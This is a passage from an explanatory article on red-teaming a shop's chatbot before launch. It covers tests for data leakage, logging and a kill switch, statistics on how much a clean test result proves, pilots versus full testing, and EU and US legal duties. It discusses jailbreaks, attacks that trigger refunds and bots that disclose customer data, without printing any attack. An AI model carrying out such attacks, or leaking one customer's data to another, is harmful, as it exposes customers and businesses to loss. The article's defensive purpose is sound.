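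The leakage test depends on how the bot gets its information. If it retrieves orders, testers can log in as one customer and try to get another customer's orders. If the shop fine-tunes the model on old chats, it has to add the invented secrets before training, so it must plan this test well before launch week. The shop has to rely largely on its provider's answers about what the rented model itself has memorised.

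Testing also has to cover the website around the model, where most of Eurostar's flaws were. IBM's data suggest this deserves a large part of the budget. Emerging Europe reports that badly configured cloud services and compromised connected software were the two most common kinds of AI incident.

Before opening the bot to customers, the shop needs to set up full logging of its conversations and tool use. The logs will contain personal data, so the shop must restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule. It can also set an automatic alert for an unusual number of refunds. The shop should publish an address for security reports and name an employee who can switch the bot off at any hour. Ideally, the shop also tests the switch once. The UK government found that only 25% of businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents.

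The last step is to repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, filter or tools change, since an update like DPD's can make a system that passed start failing. Repeating the whole review for every small prompt edit would be impractical, but a shop can save its attack prompts and expected results, rerun the prompts automatically before each change goes live, and bring back human testers when it adds a tool or replaces the model.

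### How much a clean result is worth

If the shop tries 300 varied attacks and all of them fail, the rule of three still allows a success rate of nearly 1%. If 100,000 similar attacks follow after launch, as many as 1,000 could succeed:

highest plausible number of breaches ≈ 3 × attacks after launch ÷ attacks in the test

To bring that number down to one, the shop would need 300,000 failed attacks in its test. If it divided the 300 attacks equally among ten rules, it would also have less evidence about each rule. With only 30 attacks per rule, the true success rate against any one of them could be about 10%.

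The formula also assumes that later attackers behave like the testers. Real attackers adapt, as the participants in both Gray Swan competitions could. The calculation therefore underestimates the risk for a bot that attracts determined attackers, and it may overestimate the risk for one that nobody has a reason to attack, since there may never be 100,000 attempts.

Refund limits enforced in code reduce the possible losses when it is uncertain how many attacks will succeed. With a $50 cap on each refund, 1,000 successful attacks would cost at most $50,000, and a daily limit on total refunds would block most of those payments.

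### Testing first or launching small

Some companies would rather open a new bot to a few customers and watch closely than spend months on tests. There is a good case for this. Real customers ask questions that no tester would think of, and an employee who reads every chat will quickly find wrong prices and confusing answers. The best-known pranks did the companies little harm. A long review also delays a service that may help customers.

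A small launch is much worse at revealing security flaws. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example about filters, a pilot with 20,000 messages would contain about two attacks. A month without incidents would then mainly show that attackers hadn't noticed the bot. They are more likely to arrive after the full launch, when they could embarrass a well-known company with a screenshot or profit from a working trick.

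Customers in a pilot may accept a few odd answers, but the harm may also fall on people who never agreed to take part, such as the women whose messages Luda repeated. SecurityWeek objects on similar grounds to leaving AI testing to the public, which it calls cheaper but ethically questionable.

The better choice depends on whether the company can undo the damage. For a bot that only answers questions about sofas and has no private data, a day or two of test attacks followed by a small launch is probably enough. A bot that reads customers' records or learns from their chats needs the full tests first, because the company can't undo the disclosure of an address. Even then, the company can start small. In the first month, for instance, the bot could propose refunds for an employee to approve, which would show how often it gets them wrong before the company pays them.

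### What the law requires in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models must do adversarial testing if the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act doesn't require an ordinary shop to attack its chatbot before launch.

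A shop may still have more duties than it expects, because the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has an AI system developed and puts it into service under their own name. If a furniture shop hires an agency to build its own assistant, "Sofie", the shop may be Sofie's provider even though it rents the underlying model from someone else. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, one organisation can be both provider and deployer.

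Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule.

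Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty previously called for a "sufficient level" of knowledge, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened it in July 2026. It also delayed most of the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Those rules cover uses such as judging people's creditworthiness, so they would rarely apply to a shop's service bot but could apply to a bank's.

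One new prohibition makes resistance to jailbreaks a legal question. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended such material, as long as it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union judges safeguards partly by whether users could foreseeably get around them without significant technical changes.

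A clothing shop might offer a tool that shows customers how a coat would look on them. The regulation treats try-on tools as lawful if they expose no intimate parts. But if the shop counts as the tool's provider and a well-known trick makes the tool undress people in images, the shop may be breaking the law unless it has taken adequate steps to prevent this. If the shop is just a deployer, it breaks the ban only if the shop itself uses the tool to undress people in images.

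Calling a launch a pilot doesn't exempt it from the EU AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A shop that tries its bot on 1% of its customers should therefore assume that those customers must be told they are talking to a bot.

Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, comes closest to requiring a security review. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to test their protections regularly. A shop normally has this duty for its own customers' data even when a supplier runs the software. Under Opinion 28/2024, the shop should also check that its provider developed the model lawfully.

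Showing one customer another's order counts as a data breach under the GDPR even if nobody attacked the bot. The regulation's original text requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches. Either deadline is hard to meet without logs of whose data the bot disclosed.

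The United States has no general federal law that requires businesses to test their chatbots. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long applied this power to poor data security. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Running a chatbot that gives other people's addresses to anyone who asks could meet that definition.

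In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of several failures, including not testing the accuracy of facial-recognition software before using it to look for suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using such software, so no court decided whether skipping the tests was unlawful in itself. A chatbot that gives away a discount also does far less harm than software that leads to a false accusation of theft.

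State laws add narrower duties. California forbids companies from misleading people about whether a bot is human in order to sell them something. All fifty states require notice of certain data breaches, but many of their laws cover a name only when it leaks with something more sensitive, such as a bank account number. A leaked name and address might therefore have to be reported in Europe but not in much of the United States. In every state, the FTC can also treat a shop's unsupported claim that its bot is secure as deceptive, even if nobody has broken in.
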